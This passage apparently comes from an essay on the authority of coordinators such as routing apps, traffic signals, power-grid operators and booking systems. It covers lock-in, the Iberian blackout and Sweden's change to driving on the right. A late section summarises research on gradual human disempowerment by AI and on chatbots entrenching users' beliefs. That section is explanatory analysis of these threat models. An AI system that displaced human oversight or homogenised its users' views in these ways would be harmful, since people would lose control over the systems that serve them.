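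*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, from Alexandre Bayen's group at Berkeley, presents a model of Los Angeles traffic in which some drivers know little about the minor roads and others have an app that finds them. As more drivers use the app, average travel time and total distance fall, but traffic rises in the towns beside the highways. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes an estimate that app routing could add 340,000 vehicle miles on the area's local roads. Bayen told Route Fifty (2018) that the wider effect was still "an open problem".

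In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that people using Google Maps saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time on average. Those whom the app moved to a different route saved 12.5 per cent. The simulation used the light traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected larger savings as congestion returned.

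Later work gives some reason to doubt that expectation, at least for emissions. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated several services in Florence, Milan and Rome at different levels of use. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic they helped when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as use grew. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes a theoretical model in which live recommendations can increase average travel time. Both results depend on assumptions about where people would have driven without an app.

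Unlike the drivers, the residents of a street that becomes a shortcut get no directive from the app, so Raz's test doesn't apply to them. They put up with noise, pollution and worn-out roads, and *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) also lists danger outside schools and jams that block the way to hospitals. Like the tenants whose landlords followed RealPage, they are harmed by an arrangement that other people follow for their own benefit.

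### Asking drivers to take a detour

Some researchers have built systems that advise some drivers to take slower routes to benefit others, which they call social routing. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports a study in which routes close to the best overall pattern cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 per cent, though this saved only one to three minutes per person. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* found that full compliance on a large real road network would save 3.6 per cent of total travel time. A city should therefore expect a much smaller saving than the 15 minutes in 60 in Pigou's example.

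Not everyone follows such advice. In a trial in Amsterdam, about 20,000 participants received advice that spread traffic across routes. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* reports that they followed half of the route advice they received while driving, a share it describes as high. *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice*, which analysed data from an app in the city, found that travellers tended to prefer their usual routes and habits to personalised guidance. Both findings concern willingness to take advice of all kinds, much of which would have suited the driver too.

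*Travelers' compliance with social routing advice*, a Dutch study by van Essen, Thomas and colleagues, offers a cleaner test. In one part, people said what they would do if a route was worse for them but better for the network, and in another they made real trips. University of Twente (2018), announcing van Essen's doctoral thesis on the subject, reports that travellers sometimes took the detour but complied less in daily life than they had said they would. Van Essen and colleagues found that people who refused mostly cited the traffic they thought they would meet, and that the size of the sacrifice mattered less than expected. It still seems to matter, since Vosough and Roncoli (2024) cite eight studies in which fewer drivers complied when the detour added more time.

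So some people do accept a loss for strangers' benefit. Since salience gives them no reason to, they may be acting from fairness or kindness. But they may also trust that the app has found a better route, in which case they would be making the sacrifice by mistake. A routing system designed to rely on fairness would have to tell drivers when it was sending them on a longer route and show them that they would get their turn on the bridge.

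### Traffic lights

A traffic light can impose the same sacrifice without relying on goodwill. Suppose a city lengthens the green phase on a main road, which saves 60 drivers five seconds each and makes 10 drivers on a side street wait 20 seconds longer, for a net saving of 100 seconds. The side-street drivers can't choose the better phase for themselves, and running the red light would risk a crash and a fine.

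Google's Green Light project uses a learned model to estimate traffic patterns from Google Maps data and recommend changes to a city's existing signal plans, including coordinated green lights along several junctions. City engineers decide whether to apply them. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reported that the system was in use at 114 Boston intersections and in 18 cities. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reported that about 20 cities were using it in July 2026 and that Vancouver could withdraw on 60 days' notice.

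Google cites reductions of up to 30 per cent in stops and up to 10 per cent in emissions. According to a footnote to its *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the figure for stops comes from the company's own early comparisons of traffic before and after changes in 2022 and 2023, and the emissions figure is modelled. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes a rival tool by a researcher named Liu, which cut time at intersections in Birmingham, Michigan, by up to 20 per cent and stops by up to 30 per cent. Liu put little weight on either set of numbers, because Birmingham had fixed-time lights that had not been updated recently, and a city with newly retimed lights would gain much less.

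Even a large fall in stops wouldn't show whether the side street was worse off as a result. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports more than 100 retimed or coordinated intersections across 20 neighbourhoods, but an average over all of them could hide a junction where pedestrians now wait longer to cross. Those pedestrians can, however, complain to the mayor.

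### Balancing a power grid

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power stations and batteries must supply what customers are using at every moment. When supply falls short, the large spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 cycles a second in Europe or 60 in North America. Many generators and batteries respond automatically within seconds. The control centre then adjusts the output of selected plants to bring the frequency back. Every few minutes, a program recalculates how much each plant should produce.

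This calculation, known as dispatch, looks for the cheapest safe way to meet demand. Plants offer amounts of power at given prices, and the operator adds forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. The safety rules limit how much power each line may carry and require the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one line or plant.

Suppose a northern town needs 30 megawatts and a southern town needs 60. A northern plant can produce 100 megawatts at £20 per megawatt-hour, and a southern plant can produce the same amount at £80. Making all 90 megawatts in the north would be cheapest, at £1,800 an hour. Two lines join the towns, and each can carry 40 megawatts. But if one fails, the other must take over its load, so the operator sends no more than 40 megawatts in total. The northern plant therefore produces 70 megawatts and the southern plant 20, which costs £3,000 an hour.

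The calculation also produces local prices. Another megawatt-hour costs £20 in the north and £80 in the south, because no more northern power can safely reach the southern town. At £20, the northern plant gains nothing by producing more than its instructions say. If the market paid £80 in both places, the plant would gain £60 from every extra megawatt-hour, and would give up that money by following instructions to hold back. Texas uses local prices. Spain normally has a single wholesale price for the mainland, so its grid operator has to rely more on instructions that change the market's results. Local prices do for power stations roughly what the toll did for the bridge, but they also make southern customers pay more.

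Operators routinely use learned models to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. They usually still calculate dispatch with an explicit optimisation, whose objective and limits engineers can read. Researchers have trained models to approximate this optimisation faster and to choose which lines to switch, and the French grid operator RTE has run competitions for such systems on simulated grids. Most of this work is still at the trial stage. A bad forecast costs money and uses up reserves, but a bad switching decision can overload a line at once, so operators have good reason to keep the explicit calculation rather than let a learned model control the grid directly.

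### Who loses power in a shortage

If the operator runs out of plants and reserves, it can pay large customers to use less. If that is not enough, it must order utilities to disconnect people. Utilities usually exempt lines that serve hospitals and other essential users, and rotate the cuts among the rest. As a last defence, automatic switches disconnect whole districts if the frequency falls too far.

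Suppose a city is 10 per cent short of power for five hours. If the utility divides its customers into ten equal groups and cuts off one at a time, each group loses power for half an hour. Without the cuts, suppose there is a one in 20 chance of a 12-hour blackout, an average loss of 36 minutes per customer. Every household does better on average under the rota than with no cuts, though it would do better still if its neighbours took all of them. It can't skip its turn, because the utility controls the switch. As with the port's automatic barrier, there is no directive to disobey.

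Utilities can rotate outages only while they have enough lines to switch between. When a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, the power shortage was so large that some utilities had few lines left to switch to after protecting critical customers. Some homes were without power for days, while nearby homes on protected lines never lost it.

The state has since put much of the burden on new large consumers, such as data centres. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires utilities to be able to cut power, whenever the operator orders disconnections, to customers who connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025. The law exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. Utilities must also consult the customer, as far as feasible, about how to make the cuts.

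Other rules apply to new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, or a lower threshold if the state's Public Utility Commission sets one. These sites must disclose any on-site generators that could meet at least half of their demand. Once the operator has used nearly all the services available in the market, it may have the utility tell such a site to run its generators or cut its consumption, but not to break environmental rules. The law also creates a paid service in which large customers compete to offer reductions in demand before an expected emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice and must stay off until the emergency ends or the operator can safely reconnect them.

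A data centre could avoid some of these limits by buying its power from a plant next door, so the commission has had to decide how far the duty extends. On 24 July 2026 it approved the first such arrangement under the new law. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that the order doesn't cap emergency cuts at the capacity of the neighbouring plant. The operator could therefore order a data centre using 300 megawatts beside a 200-megawatt plant to cut more than 200 megawatts.

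These terms answer several objections to a coordinator that asks for sacrifices. An elected legislature set them, a company that connects in 2026 can read them first, and it gets paid under the voluntary scheme. Such a company comes close to giving the consent that Green requires. A family with an electric heater, by contrast, never negotiated anything with the operator. The cut-off date is harder to defend, because a new data centre must be ready for disconnection while an identical one that connected a month earlier need not be. Legislators may have had good practical reasons, since old sites lack the equipment and planned on other terms, but the date gives established users an advantage similar to the one Boston's old school hours gave the families who were content with them.

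### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, lasting up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up the legally required inquiry. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the inquiry's 49 members came from grid operators, coordination centres and regulators, and two experts from unaffected countries led it.

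The inquiry found that the grid's problem was excess voltage rather than a shortage of power. This is partly explained by reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. A generator lowers the local voltage by absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises when it stops.

Shortly after noon, the flow of power across the Iberian grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised voltages. From 12:32, large wind and solar plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more in the following two seconds. Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive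 power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Spain and Portugal then lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, describes two failures among the generators. One was that most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts will absorb only 10 when its output falls to 50, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more. Spanish rules at the time set up this arrangement, so a solar farm that followed them exactly still helped push the voltage up.

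Conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, were supposed to match the operator's target for reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time. Some fell short, though the panel acknowledged that some may have had exemptions. Plants faced no economic penalty for missing the target. According to pv magazine, the grid operator also couldn't see in real time how far the reactive power it received fell below what it had requested. An operator in that position is like a coordinator of Pigou's two roads who can't see the bridge.

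Other plants disconnected too early. Owners fit protective switches so that high voltage won't damage their equipment, but the rules require plants to stay connected through short spikes to protect the grid. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke these requirements. Disconnecting protects the owner and shifts the problem to everyone else, as the driver does by slipping onto the bridge, but the owners may not have deliberately put their own interests ahead of the grid's. Power Magazine notes that some plants' voltage-control settings seem to have been the manufacturer's defaults, and the protection settings may have been wrong for a similarly ordinary reason.

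The grid operator's equipment was also slow, because engineers had to manually connect the reactors that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to add the rest. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, the voltage at which some plants were allowed to disconnect. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors, voltage limits in line with the rest of Europe, and plants that respond to voltage directly. It did not identify learned models as a cause.

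As the frequency fell, automatic switches cut off customers in both countries, as designed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that these defences could not have contained an incident of this kind. The plan was meant for a different emergency, because disconnecting homes corrects a shortage of power but doesn't bring down a voltage that is already too high. Those households lost their electricity seconds before everyone else, and cutting them off didn't spare anyone the blackout. A coordinator's right to ask for a sacrifice depends partly on the sacrifice doing some good.

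The panel said it was not assigning liability, and Spaniards have since argued over who was liable. Industry associations said in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025) that the law had not allowed renewable plants to help control voltage. Spain changed that rule in June 2025. According to El Correo de Andalucía's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026), the Spanish energy official Joan Groizard told a parliamentary inquiry that the regulator had taken nearly five years to make the change because some companies objected, and that some had financial reasons to object. He also insisted that the existing rules were clear and the companies should have obeyed them.

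In April 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and plants belonging to several large energy companies, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by 3 December the CNMC had worked out the first proposed fines, for minor breaches. None of these fines is final, and a breach of the rules needn't have contributed to the blackout. The CNMC has also criticised the plans for restarting the grid, which nobody had ever tested in full, according to Sur in English's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

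### Public and private coordinators

Grid operators differ from navigation apps because the law specifies their aims and whom they may disconnect, and regulators can investigate and fine them. Public ownership doesn't explain the difference, since Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, belongs to a company with shareholders. When the Iberian grid failed, European law required an inquiry, and the grid operators had to explain their decisions to it. If a navigation company's routes block an ambulance, the company may get bad publicity, but in most places no authority approved its objective beforehand or has a standing duty to investigate it.

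A public mandate didn't make Spain's generators comply, and half the advice in Amsterdam worked on drivers' goodwill alone. But a mandate lets a coordinator do things that an app can't do openly for long. The coordinator can compensate a power plant that has to hold back, punish one that cheats, and warn a data centre before it is built that it may have to switch off. If a navigation company announced that it was sending a tenth of its users on detours, they would have to trust a firm that chose the objective and keeps the records, and they could switch to a rival's app instead.

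The usual selfish app needs much less authority over its users, because it serves them one at a time and they can ignore it. Its weakness is its effect on people who live on the streets its users drive through. These residents can't vote on the routing formula or ask the company for a rota, so they have to persuade the council to put up a no-entry sign, narrow the road or ban a turn. The app then sends drivers another way, which may be down the next street.

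## How a coordinator becomes one that nobody can leave

A driver who dislikes her navigation app can install another in a minute, and it will find her a route even if none of her neighbours use it. A haulier can't switch away from her port's booking system so easily, because the unloading crews plan their day by it. If she booked a slot through another system, no crew would be there to meet her.

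Users can lose the ability to leave a coordinator without anyone planning it. Suppose three booking systems start up at a port in the same month. One signs up a few more firms than the others, perhaps because its salesman lives nearby. A newcomer asks around, hears that name most often and expects the crews to use that system, so she picks it too, making it a more obvious choice for the next newcomer. Before long the crews stop checking the other two systems, and their owners stop maintaining them. The clerks who used to arrange arrivals by telephone retire, and no firm trains replacements. Ten years later the port has one system. No rule forbids the hauliers to leave it, but they have lost their exit, the practical ability to stop following a coordinator without prohibitive losses.

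### One hundred hauliers

Suppose all 100 hauliers at the port use the incumbent system. Each haulier gets a value of 1 for every haulier on the system, including herself. A better rival system would give each of its users 1.5 for every haulier on it.

| Hauliers on the rival | Worth to each haulier on the incumbent | Worth to each haulier on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | – |
| **1** | 99 | 1.5 |
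| **40** | 60 | 60 |
| **41** | 59 | 61.5 |
| **67** | 33 | 100.5 |
| **100** | – | 150 |

Each haulier gets 100 if she stays and 1.5 if she leaves alone. If everyone left together, each would get 150. This is lock-in, in which people stay with an arrangement because nobody gains by leaving alone, even if all would gain by leaving together.

A haulier does better by leaving than by staying only if at least 40 others leave too. If 40 others go, she gets 61.5 by joining them and 60 by staying. If only 39 go, she gets 60 by joining them and 61 by staying. But even a group of 41 is worse off at first, because each member had 100 before. At least 67 must go for them to be better off immediately. A smaller group has to trust the others to follow. The others would have reason to, since a haulier left behind by 41 others gets 59 and could get 63 by joining them.

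A better rival reduces the number of hauliers who have to move together but hardly helps one who leaves alone. If the rival were worth 3 per user, 26 hauliers would be enough, but a haulier who left alone would still get only 3.

### Typewriters and chance

The best-known account of lock-in concerns the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer who began with the keys in alphabetical order and rearranged them by trial and error so that the metal arms jammed less often. Mechanics at Remington finished the design in 1873, putting all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in one row so that a salesman could type the brand name quickly.

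QWERTY's lead was small at first. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival machines had no type arms to jam, and some of these used a more sensible keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Touch typing emerged late in the decade, and its developers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

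David gave three reasons. First, a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its keyboard. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn. Third, manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive. David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s found August Dvorak's later layout so much faster that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Still, hardly anyone switched. He described people in this market as "free to choose" and yet "held fast in the grip of events long forgotten".

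In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) showed how chance can decide which technology wins. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side. Something as small as a dog running into the road might lead the early drivers to pick one side, and then everyone would follow. In his main model, newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

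Suppose that half the firms arriving at the port prefer booking system A by 11 points, that the other half prefer system B by 11, and that each existing user of a system adds 2 points to its value. At first, each firm chooses the system it prefers. Once A is six users ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, so every later firm chooses A, even those that prefer B. On average, one system reaches a lead of six after 36 arrivals. If the first three firms happen to prefer A, there is already a three in four chance that A will be the system all later firms end up choosing.

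The better-known version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concludes that the winning technology needn't be the most efficient, that it can't be predicted from ordinary facts about supply and demand, and that standard taxes and subsidies won't easily dislodge it. In the port example, once A is 20 users ahead, even a firm that prefers B would need a subsidy worth more than 29 points to choose B.

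An early lead may be deliberate, because companies have also read Arthur's work. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that the company launched its programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas".

### Whether harmful lock-in is common

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices constrain later ones but deny that this often does harm. Sometimes the alternative was no better, as with which side of the road to drive on, and sometimes it was better but nobody could have known. They see a real failure only where somebody knew, or now knows, of a better arrangement that people could feasibly have reached and didn't. If the hauliers would lose more by moving to the rival booking system than they would ever gain from it, staying would be sensible.

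They also argue that such a failure is hard to sustain, because anyone who knows of the better arrangement can make money by organising the move. The rival system's owner could promise to pay each of the first 41 hauliers the difference between the 61.5 they would get and the 100 they gave up. This would cost about 1,580 a month until the others followed. Once all 100 had joined, the owner could charge each of them 20 a month, collect 2,000 and still leave each with 130. Arthur's early model rules this out, because he assumed that no one owned the technologies or could set their prices.

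Liebowitz and Margolis's main case is home video. They say that Sony's Betamax and VHS were nearly identical, except that VHS had a larger cassette, which could record for longer. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. When RCA brought out a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, people liked it better, and VHS overtook Betamax within months despite Sony's head start. People still often claim that Betamax was better and lost by bad luck, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online summary of the theory, still lists VHS as an inferior winner.

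The evidence on keyboards is also weaker than David made it sound. Liebowitz and Margolis called his story highly problematic in a 1990 paper, and David defended his position in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism*. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that the layout was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have managed in 1873. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no examples in the laboratory of buyers staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

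These replies work best when several companies are free to compete. They don't apply to a grid controller or a city's traffic signals, because the law usually allows only one. Even at the port, the new owner could charge 20 a month only because the hauliers couldn't easily leave the new system either. Owners may also prefer to keep rivals out. Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that competition between incompatible networks tends to end in monopoly, after which new firms find it hard to enter. They think firms probably choose incompatibility too often because it is profitable, especially for dominant firms, and they favour policies that encourage compatibility. If the port made its crews accept slots from any booking system, a haulier who was the only one to leave the incumbent would still find a crew waiting.

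### What lock-in does to Raz's test

Suppose that before there was a booking system, the hauliers managed by telephone and habit, which was worth 30 to each of them. The new system is worth 100, so it passes Raz's test. Ten years later the clerks have gone, and a haulier who tried to manage without the system would get only 5. The owner has also stopped maintaining the system, and it is now worth 20. A system worth 20 would have failed the test at the start, but it passes now because the hauliers can no longer manage as well without it.

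Lock-in makes acting alone worse, so the deeper it is, the more easily the incumbent passes Raz's test, even if every haulier would prefer the rival. A defender of Raz can reply that the test is right about what hauliers should do now, since a haulier who wants her lorry unloaded should use the slot she has, however the port came to have a single system. But authority also involves a standing to direct people, and it seems odd that an owner could strengthen that standing by letting the alternatives decay.

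Raz doesn't mention rival authorities when he states the test. In *The Morality of Freedom*, the alternative to following an authority is trying to follow one's own reasons directly. His 2006 article describes the alternative more loosely, as not being guided by that authority's directives, which could include following another authority. Even in his example of the Polish government in exile, Raz doesn't ask which claimant would have coordinated the Poles better. Kirby reads Raz's conditions as meant to ensure that authority is justified only when it provides "the best means" for people to act on their reasons. On that reading, a comparison with rivals would fit the theory, even though Raz didn't write it into the test.

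Adding the best available coordinator to the comparison doesn't solve the problem by itself. A single haulier can use the rival booking system, but it is worth only 1.5 to her if she moves alone, so the incumbent still wins. For the rival to win, the comparison has to suppose that everyone else has moved too. The rival is then worth 150 and the incumbent fails, but so would almost any coordinator. If somebody designed a system one per cent better, the incumbent would lose its authority before any haulier could use the new one. No system at the port would then have authority, although the hauliers would still have every reason to keep to their slots.

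A stricter version of the test could borrow from Liebowitz and Margolis. An incumbent would fail only if its users knew of a better coordinator, could switch to it, and would gain more than they lost by switching. It would pass if its rival were only slightly better or had merely been proposed. But someone would have to work out what users would lose by switching and whether enough of them would switch, which is difficult when nobody has used the rival at full scale.

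Another repair is to consider what the hauliers could do as a group. The argument for the port scheduler relied on their inability to agree a timetable every day, but choosing a booking system once in five years is much easier. Firms that can't coordinate their own arrivals might therefore still be able to choose who coordinates them. If they can, an incumbent they would replace has a weak claim to authority, and its claim is weaker still if it prevents them from meeting to discuss replacing it.

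The group comparison has a drawback, though, because Raz's test applies to each person separately. Suppose 70 hauliers would gain by switching coordinators and the other 30 own equipment that works only with the current one. The group comparison gives one answer for all 100, and that answer depends on how we weigh the 30 against the 70. A majority vote or a sum of gains could settle this, but somebody would have to justify the method to the 30.

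A more modest answer keeps Raz's test and uses his point that authority varies by subject. Suppose the incumbent's terms require hauliers to arrive in their slots and forbid them to share their slot data with other booking companies. Following the first instruction helps hauliers comply better with their own reasons, but following the second serves only the owner. The system can therefore have authority over when lorries arrive but not over whether hauliers help to build a replacement. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) supports this approach. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma had objected that Raz's account sets no substantive limits on authority, and the article replies that Raz did work out such limits in discussing jurisdiction, though "reluctantly and equivocally".

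This answer covers only owners who give orders that make it harder to leave. An owner with 100 users usually doesn't need to give such orders, because the number of users is enough to keep people there.

### Choices that are free and forced

In *Network Power* (2008), the political theorist David Singh Grewal examined this kind of power in standards that let people deal with one another, such as English and the rules of world trade. The more people use a standard, the more it attracts others, whatever its merits. Early users may choose it because they like it, and later ones because others have. Once the alternatives have disappeared, newcomers join because they would otherwise be cut off. Grewal argued that such a choice can be free, in that nobody orders it, and still be forced, because no acceptable alternative is left.

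In the port with systems A and B, the first firm to arrive really chooses between them, but the hundredth firm's signature on the same form is much weaker evidence of what it wants. This matters for anyone who, like Green, bases authority on consent. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume objected similarly to the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

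Philip Pettit's theory of domination gives a different reason to object. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person lacks freedom if somebody else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The incumbent's owner could start charging each haulier 98 of the 100 that the system is worth to her, and no haulier would gain by leaving on her own, because the 2 she kept would be more than the 1.5 she would get from the rival. If the owner keeps charging nothing, it is out of decency or nervousness.

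A fee of 50 would halve the number of hauliers who must leave together, from more than 40 to more than 20. This limits what a prudent owner will charge, but the owner still has a great deal of discretion, particularly if the hauliers have no easy way to find 20 others.

Pettit relied on exit in *Freedom in the Market* (2006), arguing that in a labour market that works well, workers needn't be at any one employer's mercy because they can go to another. Where exit is impossible, his theory requires some other control over the powerful party, such as a regulator who caps fees or a court that hears complaints. A grid controller that nobody can leave need not dominate anyone if the public can effectively control how it uses its power.

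Grewal's complaint can apply even when nobody controls the standard. QWERTY has no owner who could raise the price of using it, so nobody dominates typists through it in Pettit's sense. A trainee typist may still have had no real choice about which layout to learn. Hussain's objection to markets, which move people around without anyone in control, is closer to Grewal's complaint than to Pettit's.

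### Roads and languages

The obvious defence of the incumbent is that people can't leave many arrangements that nobody calls illegitimate. A British driver can't choose the right-hand side of the road. A child in Lyon grows up speaking French without choosing it. A track gauge is worth more to a railway company the more of its neighbours use it, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains, so a line that adopts its own gauge cuts itself off. Liebowitz and Margolis remark that people inherit language, customs, laws and grudges. If an arrangement were illegitimate just because people couldn't leave it, hardly any convention would be legitimate. The hauliers' system is also worth 100 to each of them because nobody has left.

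This defence succeeds against the claim that lack of exit is wrong in itself. It is less helpful to a coordinator's owner, because the rule to keep left leaves nothing further to decide, so nobody can alter it slightly to favour drivers who pay more. A booking system issues new instructions every day, and its owner can change its objective overnight. In this it is more like a highway authority, which closes lanes and sets speed limits. People may have no practical way to leave a highway authority either, but they can vote for the council above it, challenge its decisions and read its reasons.

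Languages are a mixed case. In the nineteenth century some Welsh schools punished children for speaking Welsh, and those children had a complaint against their teachers. But a Welsh speaker looking for work in an English-speaking town needed English even if no teacher had ever punished him. This is the difficulty Grewal describes, and no individual could have removed it by behaving better.

### When the followers are no longer needed

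Two papers from 2025 argue that AI could make this kind of dependence harder to escape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about whole economies, cultures and states. It argues that these systems have served people reasonably well partly because people could vote, strike or shop elsewhere, but mostly because the systems needed human work to run. If AI does that work instead, the paper argues, both kinds of influence will weaken, even without a sudden seizure of power by machines.

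Their account of how this might happen resembles the decline of alternatives at the port. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that delegate more to AI. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill they expect a machine to take over, and employers stop teaching it, so the machine becomes necessary sooner. A port might stop training clerks years before its software is good enough to replace them.

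The hauliers' numbers roughly illustrate why it matters whether a coordinator needs people. Suppose driverless lorries replace 60 of the 100 users, and their owner keeps them on the incumbent. If the remaining 40 drivers all left together, they would each get 60 from the rival instead of the 100 they had. Leaving would benefit them only if more than 40 users moved, and only 40 drivers are left. A strike would also do less damage than before, because most of the containers would still arrive.

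Kulveit and colleagues support their scenario with argument rather than measurement. Their figures for the United States, where consumer spending is around 70 per cent of output and labour's share has been stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, show how much the economy depends on people now, not that this dependence is ending. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like theirs assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. This is a serious objection to a forecast about all of humanity, but it matters less for a single port, because a booking system can lock in its users without improving, as the one that fell in value from 100 to 20 did.

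The other paper, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), is about beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives shrink or vanish. They suggest that chatbots could cause this by learning people's opinions and repeating them back.

In one mathematical model, a chatbot and a group of people estimate the same quantity, and everyone keeps taking new but imperfect measurements. Each person tells the chatbot what she believes, and it combines the answers and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, though it includes her opinion, so she counts that opinion twice and becomes more confident in it. She then tells the chatbot this more confident opinion.

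The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by how much the chatbot trusts them and by how much they trust it. If the product is below 1, everyone approaches the truth as new measurements come in. If it is above 1, the group becomes confident of a false answer. With 100 people, a trust of 0.1 in each direction gives exactly 1 and a trust of 0.2 gives 4, so a product above 1 is easy to reach in theory. Qiu and colleagues point out that very large groups do not necessarily exceed 1, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows.

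They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people discussed four contentious topics from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority that, unknown to them, only summarised their own views. Their opinions started out varied but ended close to one extreme on every topic. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and had given them no new evidence about the topics, so the result mostly shows that the mechanism works when nothing opposes it.

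The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages across 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over about a year. For concepts connected with morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, variety fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. Less varied messages also don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs, since people may have settled into using the chatbot for fewer things.

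Agreement is enough to keep drivers safe, but it doesn't make an estimate true. A coordinator can therefore do its job well while its users lose the ability to judge it. Suppose the hauliers ask a chatbot which booking system is best, and the chatbot has learned from hauliers who have only ever used the incumbent. Its advice would repeat their own habits. If nobody then knew that the rival was better, Liebowitz and Margolis would have to class the hauliers' situation as regrettable bad luck, not an avoidable failure.

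## Whether a dominant coordinator can be replaced

Hauliers can stay with a poor booking system for years because none of them gains by switching alone. Drivers have even more reason not to switch sides of the road alone, since they could crash, yet several countries have changed sides. On 3 September 1967 Sweden, which had 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right.

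### How Sweden changed sides

The Swedish Parliament had first considered switching to driving on the right about forty years earlier. In a non-binding referendum in 1955, 83 per cent of voters chose to keep left, on a turnout of about 53 per cent. In May 1963 Parliament voted almost six to one for the change anyway. Keeping left worked well enough among Swedes, but it no longer matched what their neighbours did. Baldwin, an American highway official, reports in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* that other European countries were pressing Sweden to conform and that cross-border traffic was growing fast, from 1.5 million vehicles in 1955 to a forecast 15 to 20 million in 1970. Most Swedish cars also already had the steering wheel on the left, which put the driver next to the kerb.

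A national commission of six people planned the change. Road authorities replaced or added about 220,000 signs and altered about 800 sets of traffic lights. They painted the new lane markings in white before the changeover and told drivers to keep following the old yellow ones until then. The commission also decided not to let people practise beforehand. In simulations, drivers who switched from left to right and back again made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left throughout.

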